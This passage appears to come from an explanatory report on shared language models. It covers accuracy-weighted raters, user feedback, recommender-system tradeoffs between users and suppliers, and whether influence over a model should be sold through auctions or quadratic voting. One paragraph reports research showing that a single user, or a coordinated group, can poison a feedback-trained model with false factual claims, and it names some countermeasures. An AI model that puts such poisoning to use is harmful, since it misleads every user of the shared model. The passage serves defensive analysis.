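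The extension also covers a platform that can ask only one rater per round. The platform picks a rater with probability proportional to that rater's weight, then updates only that weight. In simulations with five raters, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds when all five reported each round, and nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds when only one did. This was an easy test, because the best rater's reports were off by at most 0.1 and everyone else's by at least 0.45.

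The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were busy or idle. Accuracy weighting had the highest win rate of the methods they compared. However, that rate counts only cases that the tuned model gets right and the original gets wrong, so it ignores cases where fine-tuning made a right answer wrong.

### When raters disagree about values

Few questions put to a language model have answers that a sensor can check. A provider can instead estimate the truth from the raters' agreement, but this rewards siding with the majority. Suppose a standard method of this kind starts by assuming that each of five raters is right 70% of the time, and four of them choose the first answer. The method then estimates a 99% chance that the fifth rater is right if they agree with the other four, but only 7% if they disagree. Even a rater who is certain that the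 others are wrong will therefore get more weight by agreeing with them.

Hao and Duan treat customers' preferences as the truth revealed later, so a difference in values counts as an error. Suppose 60% of customers prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. Three raters share the majority's taste, two share the minority's, and all five report their own taste with certainty. Each majority rater's average squared error is then 0.4, and each minority rater's is 0.6. With $\alpha=0.12$, the two minority raters' combined share of the weight falls from 40% to 16% after 50 rounds and 5% after 100, even though they perfectly represent the minority of customers.

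A rater can avoid this by reporting 0.6, the share of customers who prefer short answers, which has an average error of only 0.24. So both groups do best by predicting what customers prefer, and their reports then contain no information about their own values. The honesty proof rules out this conflict by treating a rater's preference and their prediction of the outcome as the same number.

Payments based on other raters' answers are a partial solution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so a minority opinion can score well. A provider could also use accuracy weights only for factual comparisons and give raters fixed votes on questions of value. Someone would then have to decide which questions are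 factual, and a rater with a reduced weight on factual questions would have a reason to argue that a question was about values.

### Feedback from ordinary users

Users produce far more feedback than hired raters, and they know what they wanted when they asked a question. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions to answers from Meta's chatbot, with no major filtering. Users seldom react to a refusal with "Love", so the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. The developers combined it with two other reward models, one trained on experts' comparisons and one trained to detect harmful answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a case in which a user praised a model for an answer that broke the model's safety rules.

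Noisy feedback can still be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers with and without users' feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges frequently preferred the worse revision. A provider that uses such judges to decide what to keep may therefore discard some of the most valuable feedback.

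Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, filter users by how carefully they seem to choose. Sometimes a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li propose taking one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If the stronger model's answer is better with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $a$ between 0 and 1 picks it with probability

$$\tfrac12+a\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

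A user who picks at random has an attentiveness of 0. In tests with 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices, training only on the choices of the most attentive 80% raised the tuned model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 58% to 64% in another. When both answers came from the same model, this filtering did not help, because careful and careless users then look alike.

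The filter assumes that all attentive users share the same average preference. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user with unusual tastes sincerely prefers the weaker model's answer half the time. The formula gives this user an attentiveness of 0, the same as someone who flips a coin. A user who answers 45 comparisons carefully and lies about five would typically score at least 0.69. The filter therefore removes careless users and some sincere dissenters, but not users who lie selectively.

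*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user without special access can lastingly change what a feedback-trained model tells everyone, including by planting false factual claims. The evidence covers only a single user, but a coordinated group could do at least as much, and its votes would look like independent agreement, which consensus-based weighting rewards. A provider can limit how much each verified account contributes and compare the model's factual answers before and after each update.

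### An owner and a public who curate in turn

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a model's owner and then the public select training data, in a cycle that repeats indefinitely. In each cycle, the owner favours some of the model's outputs and trains the next model on them. The public then shares or upvotes the new model's outputs, and those become part of the data for later models.

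If the owner and the public have the same favourite outputs, all other outputs disappear, and their agreement speeds this up. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If their favourites don't overlap at all, the owner's survive and the public decides only among those.

Falahati and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy for both the owner and the public. Given the long-run outcomes above, an honest owner always ends up with one of its favourites and can't do better, while an honest public gets its favourite among the options the owner leaves. This makes the process a serial dictatorship in which the owner always goes first, and serial dictatorships are strategyproof.

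The owner has absolute priority only under the idealisation that each new model exactly reproduces the owner's selection. If the public's choices shaped the next model as directly as the owner's, strength of preference would matter again. Suppose the owner prefers output X by 0.1 and the public prefers Y by 2. When each side selects from a large pool, it multiplies the odds of its preferred output by the exponential of its strength of preference. The odds of Y would then grow by a factor of $e^{1.9}\approx6.7$ per cycle, and the owner could reverse this by claiming to prefer X by 3.

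In an experiment with GPT-2, the owner preferred answers of three or four words and the public preferred five or six. The average length settled at around four words, which fits the theory, but nobody in the experiment tried to misreport.

The truthfulness theorem covers two parties with fixed preferences who care only about the final outcome, so a public that cares about next year's model may still gain by exaggerating its preferences now. The theorem also treats the public as a single participant with one set of preferences, so it does not cover conflicts between users over what to report.

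## What recommender systems show about serving several parties

A recommender system chooses which songs, videos, products or posts to show each user. Every list of recommendations affects at least three parties: the user who sees it, the suppliers whose items compete for a place on it, and the platform that earns money from both. Platforms have traded off these parties' interests for years, and researchers have tested how users and suppliers respond, in one case with 4.9 million people.

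### Who counts as a party

Abdollahpouri and colleagues' 2020 survey defined multistakeholder evaluation as judging the quality of recommendations across several groups. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) build on this definition in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* and list more groups than the obvious three. In music streaming, songwriters earn royalties from the recordings a service recommends, and concert venues sell tickets to people who discover an artist there. When a system recommends children's books to teachers, the children never see the recommendations but have to read the books. Patients are in a similar position when their hospitals share a language model.

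Each group needs its own measure, such as ratings for listeners, revenue and exposure for record labels, and ticket sales for venues. Standard research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone but the user, so evaluators usually have to collect this information themselves. Burke and colleagues point out that a platform can measure its effect on a group without giving that group any weight in the ranking. They add that platforms rarely discuss the interests they balance. Spotify is an exception. It says at the bottom of a page about recommendations that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence them.

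### Bonuses and floors

Suppose a music service ranks four songs for a listener. A large label owns songs A and B, which are worth 10 and 9 to the listener, and a small label owns C and D, which are worth 6 and 5. The four positions get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the listener's attention.

| Order | Average value to the listener | Small label's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 8.4 | 30% |
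| A, C, B, D | 8.1 | 40% |
| A, C, D, B | 7.7 | 50% |
| C, A, D, B | 7.3 | 60% |

Without any constraint, the service ranks the songs by their value to the listener. If it guarantees the small label at least 40% of attention, the best order swaps B and C. This exposure floor reduces the value to the listener by 0.3, or about 3.6%.

The service could instead give each party a weighted score. It might add a bonus of 3.5 to the small label's songs and sort by the total, which also produces the order A, C, B, D. Raising the bonus to 4.5 makes the small label's share jump to 60%.

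A bonus limits how much value listeners can lose to exposure, while a floor guarantees the exposure however much they lose. If the listener valued C at 2 and D at 1, a bonus of 3.5 would leave the original order in place and the small label would stay at 30%. A floor of 40% would still force the swap, and the listener would lose 0.7.

*Feedback Shaping* (2019) describes how LinkedIn's feed estimates how much each creator's future posting depends on feedback, then adds a corresponding bonus to the usual prediction of what the reader will like. In online tests, this helped creators without making the feed worse for readers. However, a creator who understood the rule could try to earn a larger bonus by not posting whenever feedback stopped.

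### Giving each list to one party's agent

A platform with several fairness goals can represent each one with a software agent. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in a system called SCRUF-D. When a user arrives, SCRUF-D decides which agents may influence that user's list. An ordinary recommender then scores the items, and SCRUF-D re-ranks the items by combining these scores with the chosen agents' preferences. Because the re-ranking happens after scoring, the platform can change a fairness goal without retraining the recommender.

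Each agent tracks how fairly the system has treated its group, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, one agent wanted 20% of recommended loans to come from sectors that lenders tend to neglect. If the actual share was 15%, its fairness score was 0.75. The researchers compared three ways of choosing agents:

- **Least Fair** gives the list to the agent with the lowest score.
- **Lottery** draws one agent, with better odds for agents that are further from their target and whose items suit the user.
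- **Weighted** lets every agent below its target take part, with weights equal to the lottery's odds.

Suppose one agent has a fairness score of 0.5 and a compatibility of 0.2 with the user, and a second has scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Least Fair picks the first agent. If the lottery multiplies each agent's shortfall by the square of its compatibility, the products are 0.02 and 0.072, so the second agent gets the list 78% of the time.

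On data about small loans, Least Fair achieved high fairness but lost accuracy because it did not account for what users liked. The simplest way of combining preferences was the most successful. It added a fixed bonus of 0.5, scaled by the agent's weight, to the recommender's score for each item the agent favoured. This raised overall fairness above 0.9 with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Under this method, Lottery and Weighted performed about equally well, so a platform may need to consult only one agent per list.

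Nobody in these tests had a reason to lie, since the researchers wrote the agents and chose their targets. If real suppliers set the targets, they could gain by exaggerating. If a group with 15% of recommendations claims to need 40% instead of 20%, its fairness score falls from 0.75 to 0.375. Its shortfall rises from 0.25 to 0.625, which multiplies its lottery weight by 2.5. Random dictatorship avoids this problem because its odds don't depend on anyone's report.

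The agents also take work to set up. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its comparisons because every fairness concern would have needed its own utility function, calibrated separately for each of four datasets.

### Suppliers who may leave

Favouring a supplier can benefit users too. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives an example with two creators and eight users, in which a creator with fewer than four users leaves the platform. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second, so the second leaves if the platform sends everyone to their favourite. Both stay if the platform sends the second creator one of the other five users, who is nearly indifferent between the two. The three users who prefer the second creator then keep their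 favourite.

Suppose a favourite creator is worth 10 to a user. The nearly indifferent user values the second creator at 9, and the three users who prefer the second creator value the first at 4. Keeping both creators gives the eight users a total of 79 per period, compared with 62 after the second creator leaves.

The platform needs to know how large an audience each creator requires, and creators have a reason to overstate it. They can't safely overstate it by much, because the platform may drop a creator whose demand it can't meet. With eight users, for example, it can't satisfy both a creator who claims to need five and another who needs four. Boutilier and colleagues note that many platforms can't use payments to keep creators honest, so the limits on strategyproof rules without money apply to these platforms too. If two creators make similar content and the platform asks one to try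 something different, that creator may also refuse, hoping the platform will ask the other.

### Users who train their own feeds

Cen and colleagues tested whether users change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions, so their clicks had no effect on what they heard. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time.

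Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. Some may have taken the message as a request to click. The effect of promising personal recommendations is better evidence, because that message didn't mention any button. Participants who received it made 3.6 more likes and dislikes and 3.0 more quick skips on average, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm more.

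Extra feedback can be honest, but in a survey afterwards, one participant admitted to giving a "like" to a Blink-182 song they hated to get more punk. Others said they avoided "liking" songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described this kind of behaviour on real platforms, but that figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers and its results varied widely over ten runs.

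Boutilier and colleagues had expected strategic behaviour by users to be rare. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "strategic". They count someone as strategic only if that person anticipates how others will respond, so by their definition, choosing a song to steer a recommender designed to help the user is ordinary planning. Under either definition, the platform can't treat every click as a sincere opinion of the item.

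### Creators who follow the ranking

Creators usually can't see the ranking rule, so they copy whatever it appears to reward. *Driving the Herd* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2021) describes 240 contests in which 100 students wrote short texts for search queries. Each contest lasted five rounds, and students earned bonus marks for ranking highly. After each round, they saw every text and its rank, then revised their own.

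In some contests, the researchers placed a text of their own at the top regardless of its score. When these planted texts were very short, averaging about 30 words, students sharply shortened their own over the first four rounds. When the planted texts avoided the query's words, students removed those words too, although the real ranking rule rewarded using them. When the planted texts were off-topic, the students' texts became much less relevant. Some of these changes began to reverse by the last round, possibly because students noticed that copying didn't help.

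The students had clear incentives and few rivals, but similar behaviour occurs elsewhere. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that real web pages changed over time in much the same way, although it couldn't establish the page writers' motives. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that AI agents writing documents also copy the top-ranked one, which makes documents more alike.

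A much larger experiment on Twitter found a weaker response to extra attention. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, randomly chose a third of 4.9 million users and multiplied the ranking scores of their posts by 16 for about two weeks in 2021. These users received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets, compared with 269 for the others. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a minority. In the following two weeks, the boosted users spent about 1% more time on the platform, though most barely responded and a small group responded strongly. Users didn't know about the boost and had no new rule to learn, so the experiment measures how much they value attention, not how well they can game a ranking.

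In the theoretical model of *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), making it harder for creators to use manipulative tricks such as clickbait can lower the average quality of what users consume. A platform that discourages these tricks therefore has to check what creators do instead.

A rule about exposure can change what the system learns, even without strategic behaviour. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted "sleep reminder" content to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% instead, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment. The campaign produced data showing that users wanted more of the promoted content, and the recommender learned to supply it. An exposure floor could have a similar lasting effect, because it too produces data that the platform wouldn't otherwise collect.

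### What carries over to a shared language model

Bonuses and floors work in much the same way for a shared model as in a recommender system. Giving a small hospital extra weight in the training objective is a bonus. Harm-bounded alignment sets a floor by keeping everyone's welfare above a minimum. The MOSAIC auction chooses among finished answers, which resembles re-ranking, except that the user sees only the winning answer.

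However, a feed can meet a floor with less loss to users because it can give each user a different list. Suppose a second listener values C at 8 instead of 6, so this listener loses only 0.1 when B and C are swapped. To give the small label an average of 35% of attention, the service can make the swap for the second listener alone. If both listeners had to get the same list, the service would have to swap B and C half the time, and the listeners would lose a total of 0.2.

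A language model has some of this flexibility, because it can favour one hospital on doctors' queries and another on parents'. But it can't divide a single answer the way a recommender divides a list, where every listener sees songs from both labels. If two hospitals disagree about whether a child should take a certain medicine, a 40% floor for one hospital's view means that 40% of parents get that advice and the rest get the opposite. This is fair to the hospitals, but it makes a parent's advice depend on chance.

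Exposure is also easier to measure than influence on a model. A record label can count how often its songs appear, and an auditor can check the count. A hospital can't tell from a fine-tuned model's answers which parts are due to its own report. Measuring that influence exactly would take the same extra training run as calculating the hospital's exact payment.

The evidence on users applies only partly to people who rate a shared model's outputs. Cen and colleagues note that people who steer their own feeds are usually trying to help the algorithm learn what they want, and the results mostly affect themselves. A rater who distorts a shared model changes it for everyone, though usually only slightly. The music experiment shows that ordinary people can adapt their feedback to what they believe an algorithm measures, but not how many raters would do so to override others.

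Suppliers to a feed also compete only for relative position, so exaggeration by all of them can cancel out. As Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, if Twitter multiplied every post's score by 16, the order would stay the same. In fine-tuning with a KL penalty, however, inflated reports also weaken the reference model's influence. In the earlier example with groups of two members and one member, answer A has a probability of 73%. If both groups claim twice their true size, that probability rises to 88%, which moves the shared model's answers further from the reference model and leaves the smaller group even worse off.

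## Should influence over a shared model be for sale?

Payments can make honest reporting optimal, but a provider that charges for influence also decides that participants willing to pay more should have more of it. Two hospitals that share a model may accept this, but the patients who use the model might not.

### The case for charging

Majority voting ignores how strongly people feel. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, give the example of a community deciding whether to build a park. If 10,000 residents each value the park at $100 and 11,000 would each pay $2 to avoid it, the majority blocks a park with a net benefit of $978,000. Asking residents how strongly they feel wouldn't help, because anyone can exaggerate, but charging them for influence would make exaggerating expensive.

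VCG payments also have a moral argument in their favour, which is that a participant pays only for the loss it causes the others. If a heart centre pulls a shared model away from what a children's hospital needs, it seems fairer for the heart centre to pay for the hospital's loss.

Researchers who propose or reject payments have particular settings in mind. Sun and colleagues consider similar organisations, such as departments of one company or hospitals in one city. Soumalias and colleagues see advertising as the most natural setting for their auction, but say it could be of interest elsewhere "as long as it is reasonable to charge monetary payments". Advertisers already compete with money, and their gains are mostly financial too. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study raters, avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

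Sharing costs is a weaker reason to sell influence than it looks, since ten hospitals could split a training bill by number of patients and still have an equal say. In the earlier three-hospital example, the VCG payments covered only 25 of the 85 bill. These payments are meant to discourage misreporting, so a provider should charge them only if it expects misreporting to be a real problem.

### How wealth changes the result

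Suppose three patients share a health chatbot, and the provider must choose between plain and technical answers. Ana and Ben would each gain 4 units of wellbeing from plain answers, and Cora would gain 3 from technical ones. Ana and Ben each earn $20,000 a year, and Cora earns $200,000. Assume a dollar matters ten times as much to Ana and Ben as to Cora, so they would each pay $10 for one unit of wellbeing, while Cora would pay $100.

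| Patient | Preferred answers | Gain in wellbeing | Honest bid | Bid as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Plain | 4 | $40 | 0.20% |
| Ben | Plain | 4 | $40 | 0.20% |
| Cora | Technical | 3 | $300 | 0.15% |

In a VCG auction, technical answers win by $300 to $80, and Cora pays $80. All three bid honestly, and the auction picks the option with the highest total value in dollars. But the patients lose 8 units of wellbeing for a gain of 3. This loss doesn't show up in the dollar totals because quasi-linear utility assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

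But Cora's payment could go to Ana and Ben. With $40 each, they would be as well off as with plain answers, and Cora would still be 2.2 units better off. Posner and Weyl make a similar argument about elections. They would return the money to all voters in equal shares, so that rich people who want more influence have to pay everyone else for it, and poor people can spend the money on things they need more than influence.

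This defence works only if the provider gives the money away. But refunds bring back the reason to lie, as with the three hospitals, because Ana could increase her refund by exaggerating her bid.

Posner and Weyl also argue that rich people are often on both sides of an issue. If rich and poor users hold the same mix of preferences, each group alone would choose the same option, so giving the rich more weight changes nothing. The extra weight can change the outcome when the two groups disagree. Suppose 10% of users are rich, a dollar matters a tenth as much to them as to the others, and each of them would lose 9 units from a change that everyone else wants. The change is worth making if the others gain more than 1 unit each. A majority vote approves it however little they gain, while an auction approves it only if they gain more than 10 units each.

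They also reply that wealthy people already buy influence through lobbying and campaign donations. How well this argument applies to a shared model depends on the alternative to selling influence. If large customers would otherwise influence the model through private deals with the provider, a published price at least shows who paid for what. But if all stakeholders would otherwise have equal weights, selling influence makes their influence less equal.

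Posner and Weyl suggest that voters could pay a share of their income instead of a dollar amount. In the example, plain answers would then win by 0.40% to 0.15%. Under a VCG rule that weighted bids this way, nobody would pay, because plain answers would still win if either Ana or Ben were absent. Honest bidding would remain optimal as long as the provider could verify incomes. However, the provider would also have to judge how much a dollar matters at each income. The correction is exact here only because the example assumes the right ratio.

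### Quadratic voting

Posner and Weyl defend quadratic voting, which they had founded a company to commercialise. People buy as many votes as they like, and $v$ votes cost $v^2$, so two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100.

To see why the price is a square, suppose a voter gains $u$ if their side wins, and each extra vote raises the chance of winning by $p$. If $v$ votes cost $v^a$, the voter keeps buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth:

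$$p\,u=a\,v^{a-1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\left(\frac{p\,u}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{a-1}}$$

With $a=2$, votes are proportional to $u$, so the vote total reflects how much people care overall. With $a=1.1$, someone who cares twice as much buys 1,024 times as many votes, and the voter who cares most decides nearly everything. With $a=3$, the same person buys only 1.4 times as many. As $a$ grows further, everyone buys about one vote. Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only quadratic prices always select the option with the highest total value, if all voters agree on $p$.

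When people pay in dollars, this total still favours the rich. Quadratic prices limit one rich person's influence when many others vote. Posner and Weyl calculate that Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire former prime minister of Italy, could have spent €2.5 billion and bought only 50,000 votes, less than 0.2% of those cast in an Italian general election. But this limit depends on having many voters, and a shared model may have only a handful of paying participants. Among the three patients, Cora would buy 300 votes for every 80 that Ana and Ben bought together, and technical answers would win again.

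### Equal budgets of credits

A provider can remove the effect of wealth by giving everyone the same number of artificial credits to spend on votes. Suppose each patient gets 100 credits for two decisions. The first is again between plain and technical answers. The second is whether to add links to research papers, which would give Cora 4 units of wellbeing, while Ana and Ben would each gain 1 if the chatbot left them out. If the patients expect a vote to matter equally on both decisions, they buy votes in proportion to their gains:

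| | Votes on style | Votes on links | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9.7 for plain | 2.4 against | 94 + 6 |
| Ben | 9.7 for plain | 2.4 against | 94 + 6 |
| Cora | 6 for technical | 8 for | 36 + 64 |
| Result | Plain wins, 19.4 to 6 | Links win, 8 to 4.9 | |

This is the best outcome, with a total gain of 12. Ordinary majority voting would reject the links, for a total of 10. An auction for dollars would give Cora both decisions, for a total of 7 before payments. With credits, Cora's income no longer matters, but she can still give up influence over style to get the links, which she cares about more.

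However, several guarantees require credits to have value outside the scheme, and they have none. If there were only one decision, nobody would have a reason to save credits, so each patient would spend all 100 on ten votes and the result would be an ordinary majority vote. Lalley and Weyl therefore assume many decisions, each minor enough that people value the credits they keep for later. A provider that trains a model once would have to divide the training into many separate questions to approximate this.

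Honesty also stops being a dominant strategy. If Ana guesses that plain answers will win without her, she can spend all her credits on opposing links. Plain answers still win, by 9.7 to 6, but the links now lose by 12.4 to 8. Ana gains 1 unit and Cora loses 4. Ana only has to predict how the others will vote, whereas if votes were sold for money, she would have to pay for the extra ones with something she could use elsewhere.

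Credits also can't show who cares most overall. If both decisions mattered ten times as much to Cora, perhaps because her treatment depended on them, she would still cast 6 votes on style and 8 on links. Lalley and Weyl avoid this problem by assuming that society considers the distribution of credits fair and by measuring welfare in credits. A provider that wanted to give more credits to people with greater needs would have to identify them without relying on their own reports. It would also have to check identities, since someone who divided 100 credits among four accounts would get 20 votes on a single decision instead of 10.

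The evidence for quadratic voting is encouraging but limited. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilbria for Quadratic Voting*, prove that it becomes efficient in large populations, even without the simple argument's assumption that all voters have the same chance of changing the outcome. Their later paper reports that in simulations of smaller groups, it rarely lost more than a few percent of the possible welfare. In laboratory experiments, people bought votes roughly in proportion to how much they cared. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) lists corporate governance, blockchain governance and civic engagement among the applications researchers have examined. But Lalley and Weyl advise against high-stakes uses in politics or companies until there have been more small-scale experiments, and the same caution seems right for a model that gives medical advice.

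A provider can learn some of the same information without credits by asking better questions. If each rater makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split between two strongly opposed halves. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the mix of preferences, under some assumptions about how those preferences are structured. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can also work. These methods give the provider information about honest raters, but they don't stop others from exaggerating.

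### Whether some influence should not be sold at all

Even if everyone had the same income, some people would object to selling influence. Satz, in *I am Debra Satz, co-host of the ‘Philosophy Talk’ radio show*, names four features that can make a market "noxious": weak agency; vulnerability and inequality among those who trade; harm to individuals; and harm to society. Crooked Timber's *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets* (2012) explains that harm to society includes undermining the conditions people need to deal with one another as equals.

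Satz (2023) makes two further points that apply closely to shared models: people who sell their votes trade something they don't fully own as individuals, and agency can be weak when a trade affects people who take no part in it. Two well-informed, willing and equally rich hospitals may still agree on a model that serves their patients badly. The patients can't bid, and the payment rule doesn't compensate them.

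Another philosopher, Michael Sandel, worries that markets can corrupt the things traded in them. If patients learn that a hospital paid to make a chatbot give more attention to the hospital's speciality, they may stop treating the chatbot's answers as advice, even if the answers are as accurate as before.

Posner and Weyl reply that people may buy votes in companies, so the ban on buying them in elections must reflect the needs of a particular institution, not a universal moral rule. They think ordinary vote buying deserves its bad reputation because it favours the rich and voters with the most intense preferences, but that quadratic voting with refunds would help the poor. In answer to Satz, they note that she opposes markets in human organs because she believes they harm the poor. Their reply to the objection about poverty is reasonable, but it doesn't help people outside the scheme, such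 as a hospital's patients, who don't vote and so receive no refunds.

Selling influence also faces a democratic objection, which concerns the procedure rather than the result. Everyone in a majority vote has the same opportunity to affect the outcome, but a poor person bidding against a rich one does not. Unequal influence is less troubling when people have equal means, because anyone could have bought more of it at the same sacrifice. People have equal means when they all receive the same number of credits, but usually not when they pay in dollars. The objection is strongest for a model that people can't avoid, such as one a government uses to answer questions about benefits, and weakest for a product that dissatisfied customers can easily replace.

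*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* starts from everyone an AI system will affect, and adds that others may have to speak for small children and animals. When a developer can't ask everyone, it could choose a representative group, as citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. The paper also describes anonymity, a standard democratic requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Anonymity rules out weighting votes by who casts them, but it allows an auction that treats equal bids alike, even though wealthier people can afford higher bids.

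The paper leaves open whether anonymity should apply to AI, since a developer may have good reasons to give experienced evaluators more weight. A provider can therefore refuse to sell influence without weighting every opinion equally. A cardiologist's view on heart medicine might count for more because of their expertise, even if a wealthier clinic would pay to overrule it. The paper also suggests that groups with strong disagreements could have separate AI systems. Paying for a separate model doesn't buy influence over anyone else's, but the hospitals shared a model to avoid the cost of separate ones.

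### Paying raters without selling influence

Developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, according to the same paper. Raters receive a wage for their time, and the provider decides how much each comparison counts. An advertiser, by contrast, pays to change an answer. Paying raters stays separate from selling influence as long as their pay doesn't depend on which answers they prefer and they can't accept less pay to make their comparisons count more.

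Some schemes make it less clear whether influence is for sale. If a provider deducted Park and colleagues' charge for probabilistic opinions from wages, a rater could give up $5 to move the pooled opinion. This would be easier for a rater who doesn't need the $5. A bonus for agreeing with the majority has a different fault, because raters who disagree earn less.

With many raters, a charge for influence would also be too small to bother with. Suppose a provider averages scores on a ten-point scale, and each rater values the result at $10 times the square of its distance from their own score, counted as a loss. For a rater whose score is one point away from the average of the others, the VCG payment is

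$$\$10\times\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of raters. This comes to $1.60 with five raters and a tenth of a cent with 10,000. Collecting it would cost far more than it brought in. Without the charge, this rater could gain at most about two cents by exaggerating, so the provider loses little by dropping it, unless many raters exaggerate together.

Wages still affect whose preferences shape the model, because they affect who takes the job. Suppose half of the public is poor and half is comfortable, and an hourly rate attracts 30% of the poor but only 10% of the comfortable. The raters are then 75% poor. The provider could count each comfortable rater's answers three times to match the population. It could instead select people at random and pay enough that nearly all of them accept. This costs more, but it also reaches people whom weighting by income would not represent.

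An outsider could also pay raters to favour its products. Posner and Weyl would keep private vote buying illegal even under quadratic voting, because a buyer could spread purchases among several people to avoid the rising price of each extra vote. Raters' contracts need a similar ban, although careful violations would be hard to detect.

### Sales between organisations of similar means

A provider could restrict payments to organisations for which a dollar matters about equally. Sun and colleagues' hospitals may meet this condition, but a provider shouldn't assume so. To check, it can run the rule twice, once on bids in dollars and once on bids as shares of each organisation's budget. If the chosen model differs between the two runs, as it would for the three patients, differences in wealth may be deciding the outcome. A dollar can also matter differently to organisations with equal budgets.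 A private hospital with 1,000 patients and a public one with 50,000 might have the same budget, but the public hospital has far less to spend for each patient.

The provider can also limit what is for sale. It could train a menu of candidate models before anyone bids, drop those that fail common tests of accuracy and safety, and let patients' representatives veto others. Because the menu is fixed, VCG payments would still make honest bidding optimal. The hospitals could then pay for more coverage of cardiology or paediatrics, but not for a model that had failed the tests. The representatives would need to see the test results and try the models, and the provider would have to pay for their time even if they vetoed nothing.
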